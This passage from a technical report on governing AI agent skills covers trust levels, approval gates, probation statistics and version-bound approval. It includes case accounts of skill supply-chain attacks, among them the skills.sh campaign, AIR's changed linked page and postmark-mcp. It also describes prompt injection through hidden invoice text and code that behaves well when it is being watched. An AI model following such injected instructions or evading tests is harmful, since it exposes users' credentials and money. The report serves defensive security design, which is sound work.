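This definition of "reversible" is stricter than ordinary usage. A draft in the accounts system counts as irreversible if the host program cannot remove it, even though a clerk can. Running the skill's script also counts as irreversible unless the host program can discard whatever the script changed.

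Reading is hard to classify as reversible or irreversible. Opening a file changes nothing that would need undoing, but nobody can take back a bank account number after it has left the company. The rule on irreversible actions does not cover this risk, so the permissions for files and network hosts have to.

For each irreversible action, the host program logs the request and asks a "broker" for a decision. The broker can be a person, a file of fixed rules or a remote service, or it can refuse everything. If a person does not answer in time, the request is denied. The host program then logs whether the action succeeded.

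### The invoice skill at four levels

Suppose the reviewer has signed a manifest with the narrow permissions from the registration record, and an invoice contains hidden text telling the agent to email the invoice's contents to an outsider. Under Metere's rules, the four levels would work as follows.

| Action | Unverified | Declared | Tested | Formal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read an invoice | Runs | Runs | Runs | Runs |
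| Run the bundled script | A person decides | Runs | Runs, with a check of the log | As for tested |
| Create a draft entry | A person decides | Runs | Runs, with a check of the log | As for tested |
| Email an outsider (not in the manifest) | Refused, or a person decides | Refused, or a person decides | Refused, or a person decides | Refused, or a person decides |

The bottom row has two answers because the paper gives two. In one passage the gate denies any permission that the manifest omits, and in another it sends undeclared actions to the broker, who may be a person. Refusal is better for the invoice skill because nobody processing invoices needs the agent to send email, so an approval prompt would only let someone approve it by mistake.

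The largest change in permissions comes between "unverified" and "declared". To reach "declared", a skill needs only a statement from a trusted signer who has read it and concluded that its effects stay within the listed permissions. From then on, the broker automatically approves listed actions, including irreversible ones, even if nobody has ever run the skill.

This makes the list of permissions very important. *Agent Skill Security* (2026), which sets out threats at each stage of a skill's life, places "permission inflation" at the writing stage. If the reviewer had signed Larkfield's original, much broader manifest, the agent could have used the shell and the network without a prompt.

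A skill rated "tested" must also pass a trial in which several agents try to perform destructive actions. After each round, a program compares the actual changes with the log of what the host program approved and carried out. Every change must have a matching log entry, and vice versa. The same comparison continues in normal use, and a mismatch ends the session. "Formal" requires a mathematical proof that a program can check, which Metere describes as an aspiration.

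None of the levels catches a wrong value in an otherwise permitted action. If hidden text in an invoice makes the agent put a fraudster's account number in a draft, the draft is still a permitted action on a permitted system, and the log matches. The comparison checks the operation and its target, but not the content, as Metere acknowledges. The company needs a separate check, such as comparing each account number with the one already on file for that supplier.

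### What Metere tested

Metere, who works for the company Enclawed, tested the log comparison on software called enclawed. In 27,000 runs, some were clean and others contained one of four planted faults:

- a change that bypassed the gate
- a false log entry
- an approved action that silently failed
- an action on the wrong target

The comparison detected every fault and raised no false alarms. This is a useful check of the software, but a perfect result is expected from the design because each fault creates exactly the kind of mismatch the program is built to detect.

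In a second test, models from ten families wrote 9,724 harmless and hostile requests. The unprotected software blocked none of the hostile ones, and the protected version caught 76.3%. A version with extra monitoring caught 80.2% and wrongly flagged 0.6% of the harmless requests. Metere attributes the misses to requests that the models had failed to make recognisably harmful.

Neither test compared the four levels. In the 27,000 runs, the broker approved every irreversible action, so no person had to decide. The results support the log comparison, but they do not show that "declared" skills cause less harm than "unverified" ones, or that people make better decisions when they see fewer prompts.

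### Who may raise a level

Neither the skill nor the agent should ever be able to raise the skill's trust level. Otherwise, the skill's author could write a promotion into its description, and an agent could follow an instruction to promote it. *SoK* therefore has the host program control every change of trust level and ignore any change requested in the skill's metadata.

Metere goes further and fixes the levels before the agent starts work. They cannot rise during a session, and the agent needs approval to edit a skill it has loaded. An attempted edit counts as an irreversible action, so it goes through the gate and into the log. An approved edit creates a new skill that someone must verify before the next session.

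Larsen and Moghaddam let only a person raise a skill's trust level, but a simple program may lower it after a serious failure. This is reasonable because a mistaken demotion makes some work wait for approval, while a mistaken promotion can let the skill send money or data out of the company.

Storing a skill's trust level in its own file, in a repository that agents also write to, makes every change easy to trace. But the repository has to reject any agent's change to that field, and the host program has to read the level from a fixed, verified revision rather than the working copy. A company can avoid most of this work by keeping levels in its capability registry, where agents have no permission to write.

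### Fixed levels or a continuous score

Bhardwaj's program, SkillFortify, gives a skill a value from 0 to 1 for each of four signals:

- provenance (who published and signed it)
- behaviour (what a scan found)
- community (how widely people use it)
- history (its record of security problems)

The default score is a weighted sum:

score = 0.3 × provenance + 0.3 × behaviour + 0.2 × community + 0.2 × history

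A skill needs 0.25 for "signed", 0.50 for "community verified" and 0.75 for "formally verified".

A score can combine evidence that a reviewer would struggle to weigh consistently across hundreds of skills. The program also accounts for dependencies by multiplying a skill's score by the lowest score among them. If the invoice skill scored 0.90 and its PDF library 0.60, the result would be 0.54. Better evidence can never lower the score, so a publisher is not penalised for signing a skill or fixing a fault.

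But a weighted sum lets a strength in one area make up for a serious fault in another. A popular skill from a fully verified publisher with a clean history scores 0.3 + 0 + 0.2 + 0.2, or 0.70, even if the scan has just found a critical violation, so it is labelled "community verified". A brand-new, unsigned skill that nobody has used gets the same label if its scan is clean and it has no recorded incidents, because 0.3 + 0.2 is exactly 0.50. A minimum for each signal would prevent both results.

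By default, the score also halves about every 69 days unless the publisher updates the skill. Even a skill with a perfect score would drop out of the top level after 29 days. Old software accumulates known flaws, but a short procedure with no dependencies may need no updates for years. For a company that has reviewed one exact version, setting a date for the next review is better than using a score that falls every day.

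The choice of weights matters too, but how much is unclear. When Bhardwaj tried 100 random sets of weights on ten skills, a skill's score typically varied by about 13% of its average. Bhardwaj gives 17% as the maximum for any skill, but also reports variation of 25% or more for skills with mixed evidence, where a company would most want a reliable score.

Metere objects to scores for a different reason. With a continuous scale, an agent might argue its way to more permission a little at a time, whereas a fixed level requires a decision that someone can audit and revoke. This objection applies less to SkillFortify, which calculates the score from evidence outside the conversation, but outsiders can still manipulate some of that evidence. *SoK* reports that ClawHub's most-downloaded skill had nine vulnerabilities, two critical, and owed its ranking partly to 4,000 fake downloads.

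Saha and Hemanth limited Skilldex to two trust levels because of this kind of manipulation. They argue that star ratings and promotion ladders inflate until they mean little, so Skilldex reserves "verified" for Anthropic's official skills and labels everything else "community". Skills cannot move up automatically. The drawback is that a careful independent publisher gets the same label as an anonymous account.

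The maintainers of the Skilldex registry choose which repositories to treat as official, and a nightly job marks the skills it finds there as verified. A new version can therefore receive the label without anyone at Skilldex reading it. The label never blocks an installation, because Saha and Hemanth want the registry to inform users without restricting them. A company that wants to restrict installations has to add its own rule.

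There is a stronger case for a few fixed trust levels than for numeric scores, mainly because a host program can only refuse a tool call, ask a person, or proceed and keep a log. The program has to convert a score such as 0.61 into one of these responses, and using levels makes that conversion visible. Scores are still useful for deciding which skills a reviewer should look at first.

### Approval fatigue

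Levels also affect how many decisions people have to make. Suppose the accounts agent handles 60 invoices a day, each needing one run of the script and one draft. At Metere's "unverified" level, a clerk would see 120 prompts a day. At 30 seconds each, the approvals would take an hour, and nearly all would be for ordinary work.

People who see many similar requests may start approving them without reading, a problem known as approval fatigue. Metere argues that this is unavoidable if a person must approve every irreversible action, and builds the whole scheme around reducing the number of prompts. The argument is plausible, but Metere does not measure how often users accept prompts or how carefully they read them.

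A high acceptance rate would not show whether the clerk is checking requests carefully. If one of the 120 requests is fraudulent, a perfectly attentive clerk approves 119, or 99.2%, while a clerk who approves everything scores 100%. To tell them apart, the company could occasionally insert harmless test requests that should be refused and count how many the clerk catches.

Removing prompts also adds risk. At the "declared" level, the clerk sees none of the 120 prompts, so if the reviewer misjudged the skill, the same mistake can affect every invoice. Removing prompts is an improvement only if the earlier review was good or another check replaces them.

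A script can do this kind of check. *Knowledge Activation* (Bakal, 2026) describes a "governance gradient" in a framework used at Yahoo, in which skills can operate with less human control as scripts check more of their work. For the invoice skill, a script could compare account numbers and totals and send only the mismatches to the clerk. Yahoo's framework covered 87 skills, and the 67 engineers who answered a survey reported saving an average of 2.6 hours a week. The survey measured the engineers' experience of the tools, not whether the scripts caught mistakes that a person would have caught.

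Another option is sampling, as in Larsen and Moghaddam's "autonomous-sampled" level. If the clerk checked a random 6 of the 60 drafts each day, a bad draft would have a 10% chance of being noticed. With one bad draft every day, the clerk would have just over a 50% chance of noticing at least one within a week. That may be acceptable for drafts, because someone still has to release the payment. Sampling would be a poor safeguard for the payments themselves, because the clerk would be checking after the money had gone.

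If the answer to a confirmation prompt ought to be the same every time, an administrator should replace the prompt with a rule. Zeph, for example, refuses quarantined calls even when the user has confirmed them. The clerk can then focus on decisions that depend on the invoice.

### Where declared permissions have no effect

All of this depends on the host program enforcing the permissions. Bhardwaj surveyed three major systems in February 2026. OpenClaw ran skills with the agent's full system access and did not require them to declare permissions. Anthropic moderated its official collection of skills, but no formal model limited what a running skill could do. MCP tool servers described their tools' inputs and outputs, but the protocol could not stop a server that offered file search from also running shell commands.

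Zeph enforces trust levels, but its gate applies the same restrictions to every quarantined skill and does not read the permissions in each skill's manifest. Once the invoice skill leaves quarantine, the permission rules or the operating system would have to restrict it to one folder, because this gate would not.

A skill's manifest may no longer restrict it once someone copies the skill to a different host program. To check, an administrator can install a harmless test skill that tries to read a file outside the folder declared in its manifest. If the read succeeds, the new program does not enforce the manifest.

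The company can still restrict the accounts agent as a whole by running it in a container, or under a separate user account, that can reach only the invoice folder, the accounts system and the model provider. Every skill the agent loads then shares those limits, so the company should give skills with very different needs to different agents.

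## Probation: what a period of good behaviour can show

Probation is the usual way to decide when a capability may move to a higher trust level. It works well for finding accidental faults in work the agent does often, but it gives much weaker evidence about malicious publishers, who can behave well until the probation ends.

### Writing the terms

Under the simplest published rule, from *SoK*, a skill that has behaved reliably over several supervised runs may move up to autonomous use, and a single safety violation should send it back down. *SoK* does not specify how many runs are enough or what counts as a violation, and it does not test the rule.

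In Larsen and Moghaddam's fuller path, a company starts with one department and moves its agent from "shadow" to "full" one level at a time. That department has to pass a rollback drill, in which staff return to their old tools the same day, before a second department follows. Larsen and Moghaddam measure success mainly by how long the agent takes to reach full autonomy, checked against how often performance gets worse and how often staff have to roll back. Making speed the main measure rewards early promotion, so a company should give the other two figures at least as much weight. Larsen and Moghaddam admit that their scheme lacks a promotion rule: "How outcomes should otherwise move a skill's level is open."

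A company therefore has to write its own terms. For the invented invoice skill, they might look like this:

| Term | Invoice skill |
|---|---|
| Starting permissions | Read the incoming-invoices folder, run the bundled script and create drafts, with a clerk approving every draft |
| Log | Every tool call with its inputs and result, files opened, network connections, the clerk's corrections, the skill's hash and the model version |
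| Length | At least 300 checked invoices and at least 30 days |
| Promotion | No violations, a serious-error rate below 1% at 95% confidence, and examples of every kind of invoice on the owner's list |
| Demotion | One attempted action outside the granted permissions suspends the skill |
| Who decides | The reviewer promotes; the host program suspends, and the reviewer decides whether to reinstate |
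| After promotion | The clerk checks 6 of each day's 60 drafts, chosen at random |

Probation needs both a minimum number of runs and a minimum number of days. An agent that processes 60 invoices a day would reach 300 runs in a working week, possibly without seeing a credit note or a month-end batch. If probation set only a minimum number of days, a skill that the agent used twice in a month could pass.

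The terms also treat violations and errors differently. A violation is an attempt to do something the skill isn't permitted to do, such as opening a network connection. A serious error is a wrong amount or account number in a permitted draft. If one error were enough for demotion, a skill that made one error in 1,000 invoices would have a 95% chance of being demoted within 3,000 invoices, or 50 working days.

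If one violation is enough to suspend a skill, an outsider could get a sound skill suspended by sending a PDF invoice with hidden text that makes the agent attempt a forbidden action. The host program should still suspend the skill, because it cannot determine whether the skill or the invoice caused the violation. The reviewer can then read the log and reinstate the skill if the invoice caused it.

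If the skill's content changes, the count goes back to zero, because the earlier runs tested different files. A new model version can also change how the agent follows the same instructions, so the company should repeat at least part of the probation when it switches models.

### How many clean runs are enough

For accidental faults, a short calculation gives the answer. If a skill has a chance p of going wrong on each run, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

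(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

After n clean runs, the 95% upper bound on a skill's fault rate is about 3/n, where 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded. After 300 clean runs, the bound is about 1%. A skill with a fault rate of 1% or more would complete 300 runs without a fault no more than 5% of the time.

| Clean runs | Working days at 60 a day | 95% upper bound on the fault rate | Chance that a one-in-500 fault has not appeared |
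|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1 | 4.9% | 89% |
| 300 | 5 | 1.0% | 55% |
| 1,500 | 25 | 0.2% | 5% |
| 3,000 | 50 | 0.1% | 0.2% |

A fault that occurs once in 500 runs is more likely than not to go unseen in a 300-run probation. The company needs about 1,500 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it. If one error appears, the upper bound on the error rate rises to about 4.7/n, so the skill would need about 474 runs to meet the 1% standard.

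The calculation assumes that every run has the same chance of failing and that the runs are independent. Runs that process invoices are often not independent. If 300 invoices come from ten suppliers and the fault depends on a supplier's layout, the probation has in effect tested only ten layouts. The 95% upper bound on the share of layouts that cause failures is then about 26%, however many invoices each supplier sends.

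The bound also depends on someone noticing every fault. If a clerk catches only half of them, the bound after 300 runs doubles to 2%. Unchecked runs do not count, so a clerk who checked only six drafts a day would need 50 working days to collect 300 checked runs, instead of five.

Repeated attempts also weaken the test. A skill with the one-in-500 fault has a 55% chance of passing a 300-run probation, but if its publisher can resubmit it unchanged after each failure, the chance of passing at least once in three attempts is 91%. The registry should keep failed probations on record under the skill's hash and add their results to any new attempt. A publisher can get around this by changing a few bytes and using a new account, so the reviewer should also compare new submissions with failed ones.

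### When the publisher chooses the moment

The 3/n bound assumes that p, the probability that a skill misbehaves on a given run, stays the same, but a malicious publisher controls p. The publisher can keep it at zero throughout probation and raise it to one the day after. During probation, an honest skill and a patient attacker's skill therefore produce the same log, so a longer log does not help to tell them apart.

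How much a clean probation should lower a reviewer's estimate that a skill is malicious depends on how many attackers wait until probation ends. In January, Liu, Chen and colleagues confirmed 0.16% of skills as malicious. If a reviewer starts from that rate and every attacker waits, a clean probation leaves the estimate at 0.16%, whether it lasted 300 runs or 30,000. If half of them attack during probation and the company catches them all, the estimate for the skills that pass falls to 0.08%. Nobody has measured what share of attackers act during probation.

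How much good behaviour during probation can show depends on how an attacker could change that behaviour later. If a local skill is approved by hash, any trigger for the change must already be in the files the reviewer read, perhaps as a condition on the date. The operator of a remote tool server can change what the server does at any time, so its good behaviour in March is poor evidence of what it will do in April.

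A simple model shows when waiting is worth it to an attacker. Let E be the cost of entry, which covers making a useful skill and setting up an account. Let c be the daily cost of maintaining the skill, T the length of the probation in days, G the gain from a successful attack and q the chance of success. The attack pays if:

q × G > E + c × T

In an invented example, an attacker pays $500 for entry and $10 a day for maintenance, with a 50% chance of gaining $20,000. The expected gain is $10,000, so a 30-day probation, which brings the attacker's costs to $800, would hardly deter the attack. The probation would have to last more than 950 days to make the attack unprofitable. An honest publisher facing the same costs, who expects to earn $2,000 from the skill, would give up at 150 days. Any length between 150 and 950 days would therefore exclude the honest publisher and still admit the attacker.

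Reducing the attacker's gain works better. If the skill's permissions are so narrow that a successful attack yields only $1,000, the expected gain is $500, which just covers the cost of entry. Even a short probation then makes the attack lose money on average.

In a public registry, waiting can also increase the attacker's gain, because the skill picks up users during probation. If the attack has a 50% chance of success and each extra day adds $30 to the gain, that day adds $15 to the expected gain but costs the attacker only $10, so a longer probation makes the attack more profitable. A registry can counter this by limiting how many people may install a skill on probation. The problem is smaller when a company runs its own private probation, since the attacker gains no new victims there by waiting.

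Trust scores that reward a clean record have a similar weakness. Community use and history make up 0.4 of Bhardwaj's score, and a patient publisher can build up both. An update also stops the score's gradual decay and recalculates it from current data. When a malicious update arrives, the publisher's history is still clean, so the score depends on the scan to catch the change.

### Why newcomers have to pay dues

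An attacker who can get a new identity for free can try again after being caught. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, analysed this problem for online communities such as auction sites and support forums. In their model, members of a large population are repeatedly paired at random, and each person either cooperates or cheats. Two cooperators get 1 point each, two cheaters get nothing, and someone who cheats a cooperator gets 2 while the victim loses 1. Everyone can see the full record attached to a name, but anyone can switch to a new name for free.

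If names are permanent, people can cooperate with everyone except those who misbehaved in the previous round, so no one gains by cheating. This fails when people can change names at will, because a cheat can return as a newcomer. The whole community could instead stop cooperating after any offence, but then one malicious member or one honest mistake would end cooperation for everyone.

Friedman and Resnick's solution is for newcomers to "pay their dues". A newcomer cooperates, and an established member sometimes takes advantage. This gives members a reason to keep a good record, because anyone who abandons it has to go through the newcomer stage again. They prove that, in a large population with occasional mistakes, no stable arrangement does substantially better. Honest newcomers lose out too, and the loss averages about half a point over each member's time in the community. If a tenth of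 members leave each round, that is about 5% of the benefit from full cooperation.

The argument supports making new publishers give something up, but it doesn't favour probation as the way to do it. In the model, a newcomer who pays dues loses 2 points and the established member gains 1 extra, so half of the value stays in the community. Probation is a slow start, in which newcomers handle only low-stakes business until they have a record. This is less efficient than dues because nobody receives what the newcomer gives up. Probation's advantage for a company is that it provides information about accidental faults, which the model leaves out.

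Fees are hard to set when members differ in wealth. Friedman and Resnick give an example in which money matters a hundred times less to rich members than to poor ones, so a fee large enough to deter the rich from cheating keeps the poor out altogether. A registry that charged publishers would have the same problem, because a fee high enough to deter well-funded criminals would exclude hobbyists. A bond that publishers forfeit for misconduct would cost honest publishers less in the end, but it needs an authority to judge misconduct. Friedman and Resnick, writing in 2001, saw this as a drawback of using bonds on the internet. A registry that already removes malicious skills could make those judgments.

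They also propose a pseudonym that each person can obtain only once per community. An intermediary checks the person's identity but never learns which pseudonym they use, and members distrust anyone without one. This would let people publish anonymously while making it hard for a banned publisher to start again, but it would not prevent a publisher's first attack.

The model assumes that members do not know in advance when they will leave and that cheating once gains them only a single point. These limits matter more for skills than for auctions. Friedman and Resnick note that people who plan their exit have a reason to cheat just before it. Someone who steals a company's credentials may also gain thousands of times the dues and never need the publisher account again. Dues therefore deter repeated small offences better than one large theft.

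### Patient attacks that succeeded

The XZ Utils backdoor is the best-known case of an attacker earning trust through ordinary work. XZ Utils is a set of compression programs that most Linux systems include. Someone using the name Jia Tan began sending patches in 2021, became a maintainer and was making the project's releases by 2023. Versions released in February and March 2024 contained a backdoor that could give an attacker access through SSH, the standard way to log in remotely. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, disclosed it on 29 March 2024 after investigating why logins had become slow.

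Jia Tan's patches were good evidence of an ability to write patches, but they earned Jia Tan the authority to make releases. Part of the backdoor was only in the release archives, which fewer people read than the project's main source code. The existing maintainer would have learned little from more patches about how Jia Tan would use that authority. A second person who independently built each release and compared it with the published archive would have had a better chance of finding the difference.

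In the ShadyPanda case, five browser extensions worked normally for years before their publisher sent out a malicious update in mid-2024. Some had "Featured" or "Verified" status, and one, Clean Master, had over 200,000 installations. The five had more than 300,000 installations between them at the time of the update. Chrome and Edge installed it automatically, and the extensions then checked every hour for new code to run. Koi described the case in a report that the malware catalogue Malpedia dates to 1 December 2025.

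The 4.3 million in the headline of Security Boulevard's *ShadyPanda's Years-Long Browser Hack Infected 4.3 Million Users* (2025) includes about 4 million installations of five other Edge extensions, which the same publisher launched around 2023. Koi describes two of the five as comprehensive spyware but does not report that they behaved well for years first. Of these installations, only the group of 300,000 is clear evidence that an attacker will wait years before turning an extension malicious.

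Even for that group, the motive is uncertain. Koi says the attackers adopted the long approach after marketplaces kept removing their cruder extensions, which date from 2023 and early 2024. That does not fit well with the fact that three of the long-running extensions went online in 2018 and 2019. The attackers may have planned the update from the start, decided on it late, or taken over extensions that someone else had built. A reviewer would have seen the same clean record in each case. Clean Master worked normally for about five years, and a 30-day probation would have covered less than 2% of that time.

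Koi's follow-up investigation linked more than 100 further extensions to the group. Cybersecurity Help's *DarkSpectre browser extension campaigns compromise over 8.8M users worldwide* reports that one of them waited three days before misbehaving, probably to get past marketplace reviews. A 30-day probation would outlast such a delay, and a tester could also set a sandbox's clock forward. Neither method would catch a malicious update that the publisher has not yet written.

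Software can also behave differently when it is being watched. The malicious code in the Clean Master group behaved harmlessly whenever someone opened the browser's developer tools. A skill could look for signs of a test, such as an empty mailbox or invented customer names. The company should make the probation resemble normal use as closely as possible and run its monitoring outside the environment that the skill can inspect.

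### Google Play's fourteen days

Google runs a formal probation for apps. Under Google's *App testing requirements for new personal developer accounts*, anyone with a personal account created after 13 November 2023 must test an app privately before releasing it publicly. At least 12 testers must stay enrolled for 14 consecutive days. The developer then applies for public release and answers questions about the test, and Google reviews the application, usually within a week. Google says it asks these questions partly to keep out malware and low-quality apps and to reduce fraud.

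This is a modest test for accidental faults. If all 12 testers used the app once a day, they would produce 168 runs. If no faults occurred in those runs, and every tester would have noticed and reported any that did, the upper bound on the fault rate would be 1.8%. Testers can enrol without using the app even that much, so Google asks whether they tried all the features and used the app as ordinary users would, and it can require more testing if they did too little. A company should likewise extend a probation in which little happened.

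The rule is weaker against deliberate harm, because developers choose their own testers and Google suggests asking friends, family and colleagues. Companies also sell help with the requirement. BetaTesting, for example, offers a test package for it. Buying real testing is legitimate, but it means that anyone with enough money can meet the requirement.

Google originally required 20 testers but reduced the number after independent developers complained about the burden, Android Authority reported. The requirement was too much for some honest newcomers, though a well-funded attacker would barely notice it. Friedman and Resnick found the same difficulty with entry fees.

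The test is also a condition for an app's first public release. Google advises developers to keep testing later updates but does not list another 14-day test as a condition. An app that followed Clean Master's pattern could pass the test while harmless and turn malicious years later. The rule probably still discourages people who want to publish many throwaway apps from new accounts, because each app needs its own testers and two weeks of testing. Google gives no figures on how much malware the rule has kept out.

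### Permissions that routine use should not earn

Probation gives the best evidence about actions that happen often and whose mistakes someone can undo. For example, the clerk sees many of the invoice skill's drafts, corrects the bad ones before any money moves, and soon knows which suppliers' layouts cause trouble. The log also shows which permissions the skill never used, and the reviewer can remove those when probation ends.

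Evidence about one action does not carry over to another. Suppose the company later lets the agent change suppliers' bank details, and in 50 working days the agent creates 3,000 drafts and makes 5 such changes, all correct. The upper bound on the fault rate is 0.1% for drafts but 45% for changes to bank details. At that pace, lowering the bound for bank details to 1% would take 300 correct changes, or about 12 years. Basing promotion on the combined total of 3,005 successful actions would hide this difference.

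It would be worth running 300 test changes in a copy of the company's accounts system to look for accidental faults, but a malicious skill could still behave perfectly in the test. An attacker would have every reason to design it that way, since a single false account number in the real system could redirect a large payment.

Supervising rare actions takes little time. If a clerk spends ten minutes checking each change by phoning the supplier on a number already on file, five changes in 50 working days take 50 minutes. Five requests are too few to cause approval fatigue, and dropping the call after a period of good behaviour would save the company almost no time.

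## Changes after approval: re-approval, waiting periods and withdrawal

A reviewer approves a tool or skill as it is on the day of the review, but an agent may use it for months afterwards. If the content changes in that time, the agent is running something nobody approved. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* traces the problem to the skill format, which ties trust to a skill's identity rather than to a fixed version of its content. If an attacker modifies a skill after installation, the modified skill keeps the original approval, and the format has no mechanism to notify the user.

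An approval can go out of date in four ways:

- The publisher releases a new version, and the host program may install it automatically.
- The content changes while the name and version number stay the same. This happens easily with skills, because many users copy whatever a repository contains that day.
- A web page that the skill links to changes, or the operator of a remote tool server changes what it does. The installed files stay the same.
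- The capability gets a new owner or wider permissions, perhaps without any change to its files.

Some software registries now block certain changes to packages after publication. According to *package manager trends* (2026), Packagist, which serves PHP, no longer allows changes to published versions, and PyPI, the main public registry for Python, rejects new files for releases older than 14 days. After two takeovers, the AUR, a community catalogue for Arch Linux, stopped letting people adopt abandoned packages.

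### The skills.sh campaign of July 2026

The best-documented change of this kind in a skill marketplace hit users of two AI tools, Paperclip and Browser Use. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* gives these dates:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 July | Someone using the name Karli registers a look-alike domain, creates a GitHub organisation that imitates Paperclip's and copies the project's source code |
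| 5 July | skills.sh shows the first installs of the copied skills, which are still identical to the legitimate ones |
| 6 July | Karli adds malicious code elsewhere in the repository but leaves the skills clean |
| 11 July | Karli adds a malicious setup guide to the skills, which are at number 8 on the site's trending list that day |
| 13 July | Karli publishes a related malicious package on PyPI, and defenders detect it in under two hours |
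| 20 July | Karli publishes another package on PyPI, and defenders detect it within the hour |
| 1 August | Zenity Labs finds the skills late in the day |
| 2 August | Vercel, which runs skills.sh, and GitHub remove the skills and repositories within 12 hours of Zenity's report |

The malicious setup guide led agents to run a program that collected login keys, cloud credentials and other secrets. The main skill files described ordinary tasks and directed the agent to the guide only when it needed to install or start Paperclip. Several skills referred to a sibling skill that contained the guide. A reviewer who read only the main file of one skill would have found nothing wrong, even after 11 July.

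By 2 August, the install counters for the whole family of related skills added up to more than 1.7 million. That total includes installs made while the skills were still clean, before 11 July. Zenity Labs warns that the installs are not unique users and that it does not know how many people the attack harmed. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* repeats the 1.7 million without these caveats.

The same attacker went unnoticed for three weeks on skills.sh but for less than two hours on PyPI. Kamil Mańkowski, a researcher, reported both PyPI packages, and Amazon Inspector, an automated scanning service, also reported the first. Zenity found the skills while running a large batch through its analysis system to prepare for a conference talk. Two packages and one family of skills are too few to give a detection rate for either registry, but the large difference suggests that far fewer people were checking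 new skills than new Python packages.

### A linked page, an update and an edited command

In June 2026 the security firm AIR tested what happens when a skill's files stay the same but a page it links to changes. Its skill offered to build a landing page with a Google design tool and sent the agent to an outside website for setup instructions. AIR controlled the domain, which at first led to the genuine documentation. According to The Hacker News (2026), the maintainers of a popular skill collection accepted the submission within days, and every scanner AIR tried rated it safe. After people had installed the skill, AIR replaced the page with instructions to download and run a script that only sent the user's email address to AIR.

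AIR says it reached about 26,000 agents. Nobody has confirmed this figure, and AIR was launching its own skill marketplace when it published the result. The method is easier to check. Hoppe (2026), in *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, read the skill's file and found no malicious line. Its instructions were to treat the linked documentation as "the ground truth", install whatever was missing and spare the user the technical details. Hoppe notes that a careful author would write much the same for any new tool, so the only problem was the address of the linked documentation.

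*Towards Secure Agent Skills* reports that AIR's researchers scanned 142,836 published skills and found that 17,822 of them, about one in eight, rely on outside instructions that somebody else could change. The fix is to copy those instructions into the skill's folder during review and point the skill to the copy, so that the agent reads the same text the reviewer read.

The tool server postmark-mcp turned malicious through an ordinary update. It let agents send email through Postmark, an email delivery service, and its first 15 versions worked as advertised. Version 1.0.16 added one line of code that blind-copied every message to the developer's server. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* dates that version to 17 September 2025. Postmark says it had nothing to do with the package, which impersonated the company.

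Koi, which discovered the change, guessed that about 300 organisations were using the package, assuming that a fifth of its 1,500 weekly downloads were active. ThaiCERT gives a total of just over 1,643 downloads. Postmark told users to remove the package, check their email logs and consider replacing any credentials they had sent by email. An organisation could have prevented the theft by pinning the package to version 1.0.15 and comparing each update with that version before installing it.

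*CVE-2025-54136*, a report for the security company Check Point (Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu, 2025), found that the code editor Cursor tied each approval of a tool server to the server's name in a configuration file. Developers often share such files through a project's repository. A colleague, or anyone else who could write to the repository, could wait for a user to approve the server and then replace its launch command. Cursor would run the new command every time the user opened the project, without asking for approval again.

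Check Point reported the flaw on 16 July 2025, and Cursor released version 1.3 on 29 July. Charikov and colleagues tested that version and found that any change to the configuration, even an added space, triggers a new approval prompt. This fixes the flaw they reported but would not have stopped postmark-mcp. A launch command that fetches the newest version of a package stays the same when the package changes, so Cursor would not show a new prompt.

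### Version-bound approval

Version-bound approval covers one exact content, identified by its hash, and lapses when that content changes. For a skill or a local tool server, it works as follows:

1. When the reviewer approves a version, the registry stores a copy of the files and records their hash with the permissions granted.
2. Each time the host program loads the capability, it computes the hash of the files on disk.
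3. If the hash matches the record, the host program loads the files with the recorded permissions.
4. If it does not match, the host program refuses the new content, goes back to the stored copy and notifies the owner.
5. The reviewer compares the new content with the stored copy, and either approves it under a new hash or refuses it.

The host program has to check the files at every load, not only at installation, because another program or the agent may edit them later. It should also keep the checked files in a folder the agent cannot write to. Otherwise, a script could change after it is checked but before it runs.

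Suppose a company had approved one of the Paperclip skills on 8 July, while it was clean. The setup guide added on 11 July would have changed the folder's hash, and the host program would have blocked the new content without anyone having to recognise it as malware. The hash check would not have helped a company that first reviewed the skill on 12 July, because the version under review was already malicious. Because the skills referred to one another, a company would also have needed to approve each one separately.

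The main objection to re-approval is the work it creates. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* acknowledges that asking for approval at every update conflicts with the automatic updates that make skills convenient. It proposes "delta-based consent", which asks again only when a change exceeds a threshold that the organisation sets for the skill's behaviour.

The threshold is hard to set. Counting changed lines would not work, because a single line was enough to make postmark-mcp malicious. Exempting changes to the written instructions would be worse, since Liu, Chen and colleagues found most of the harmful elements in malicious skills there. Only a person or a good automatic check can judge what a changed sentence will make an agent do. It is safer to give every change at least a quick reading and base the length of the review on the size and kind of change.

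This still saves time. In the earlier example of a strict allow-list, 80 updates a month took 20 hours to review. If 10 of them need the full 15 minutes and a reviewer can read the changes in the other 70 in three minutes each, the total falls to six hours.

### Comparing the old version with the new one

A reviewer who sees only the new version has to start again, while one who sees the differences can concentrate on them. Suppose Larkfield releases version 2.4.0 of the invented invoice skill:

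| Item | Approved version 2.3.1 | New version 2.4.0 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions requested | Read all documents, run shell commands, use the network | The same | No decision needed |
| Script | Opens only the files it receives | Also downloads exchange rates from Larkfield | Refuse network access |
| PDF library | An older fixed version | A newer fixed version that repairs a security flaw | Accept |
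| SKILL.md | Draft an entry for each invoice | Also convert foreign currencies | Accept if the finance team supplies the rates |

The first row shows why the reviewer should compare what the new version does with the permissions the company granted, rather than only comparing the two manifests. Larkfield had always requested network access, so the requests look identical even though the script has only now begun to use it. The company never granted that access, and the old grant stays in force until someone widens it. If Larkfield cannot make the skill work without the download, the company can ask for a version with only the library repair.

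For a tool server, the comparison should include the names, descriptions and inputs of its tools. Comparing permissions alone would not have revealed the change in postmark-mcp, which already needed permission to send email and could send copies without any further permission. A reviewer comparing the code would have seen a new line containing an outside email address.

A change of owner can produce an empty comparison, but it still calls for the fresh confirmation described earlier for a sale of Larkfield.

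### Waiting periods

A waiting period is the time that must pass after a new version is published before it may be installed. It gives researchers and scanners time to find a malicious release before the organisation installs it. In package managers, the programs that download software components for developers, it is usually called a cooldown. Most of the main package managers added one within about a year, starting in September 2025.

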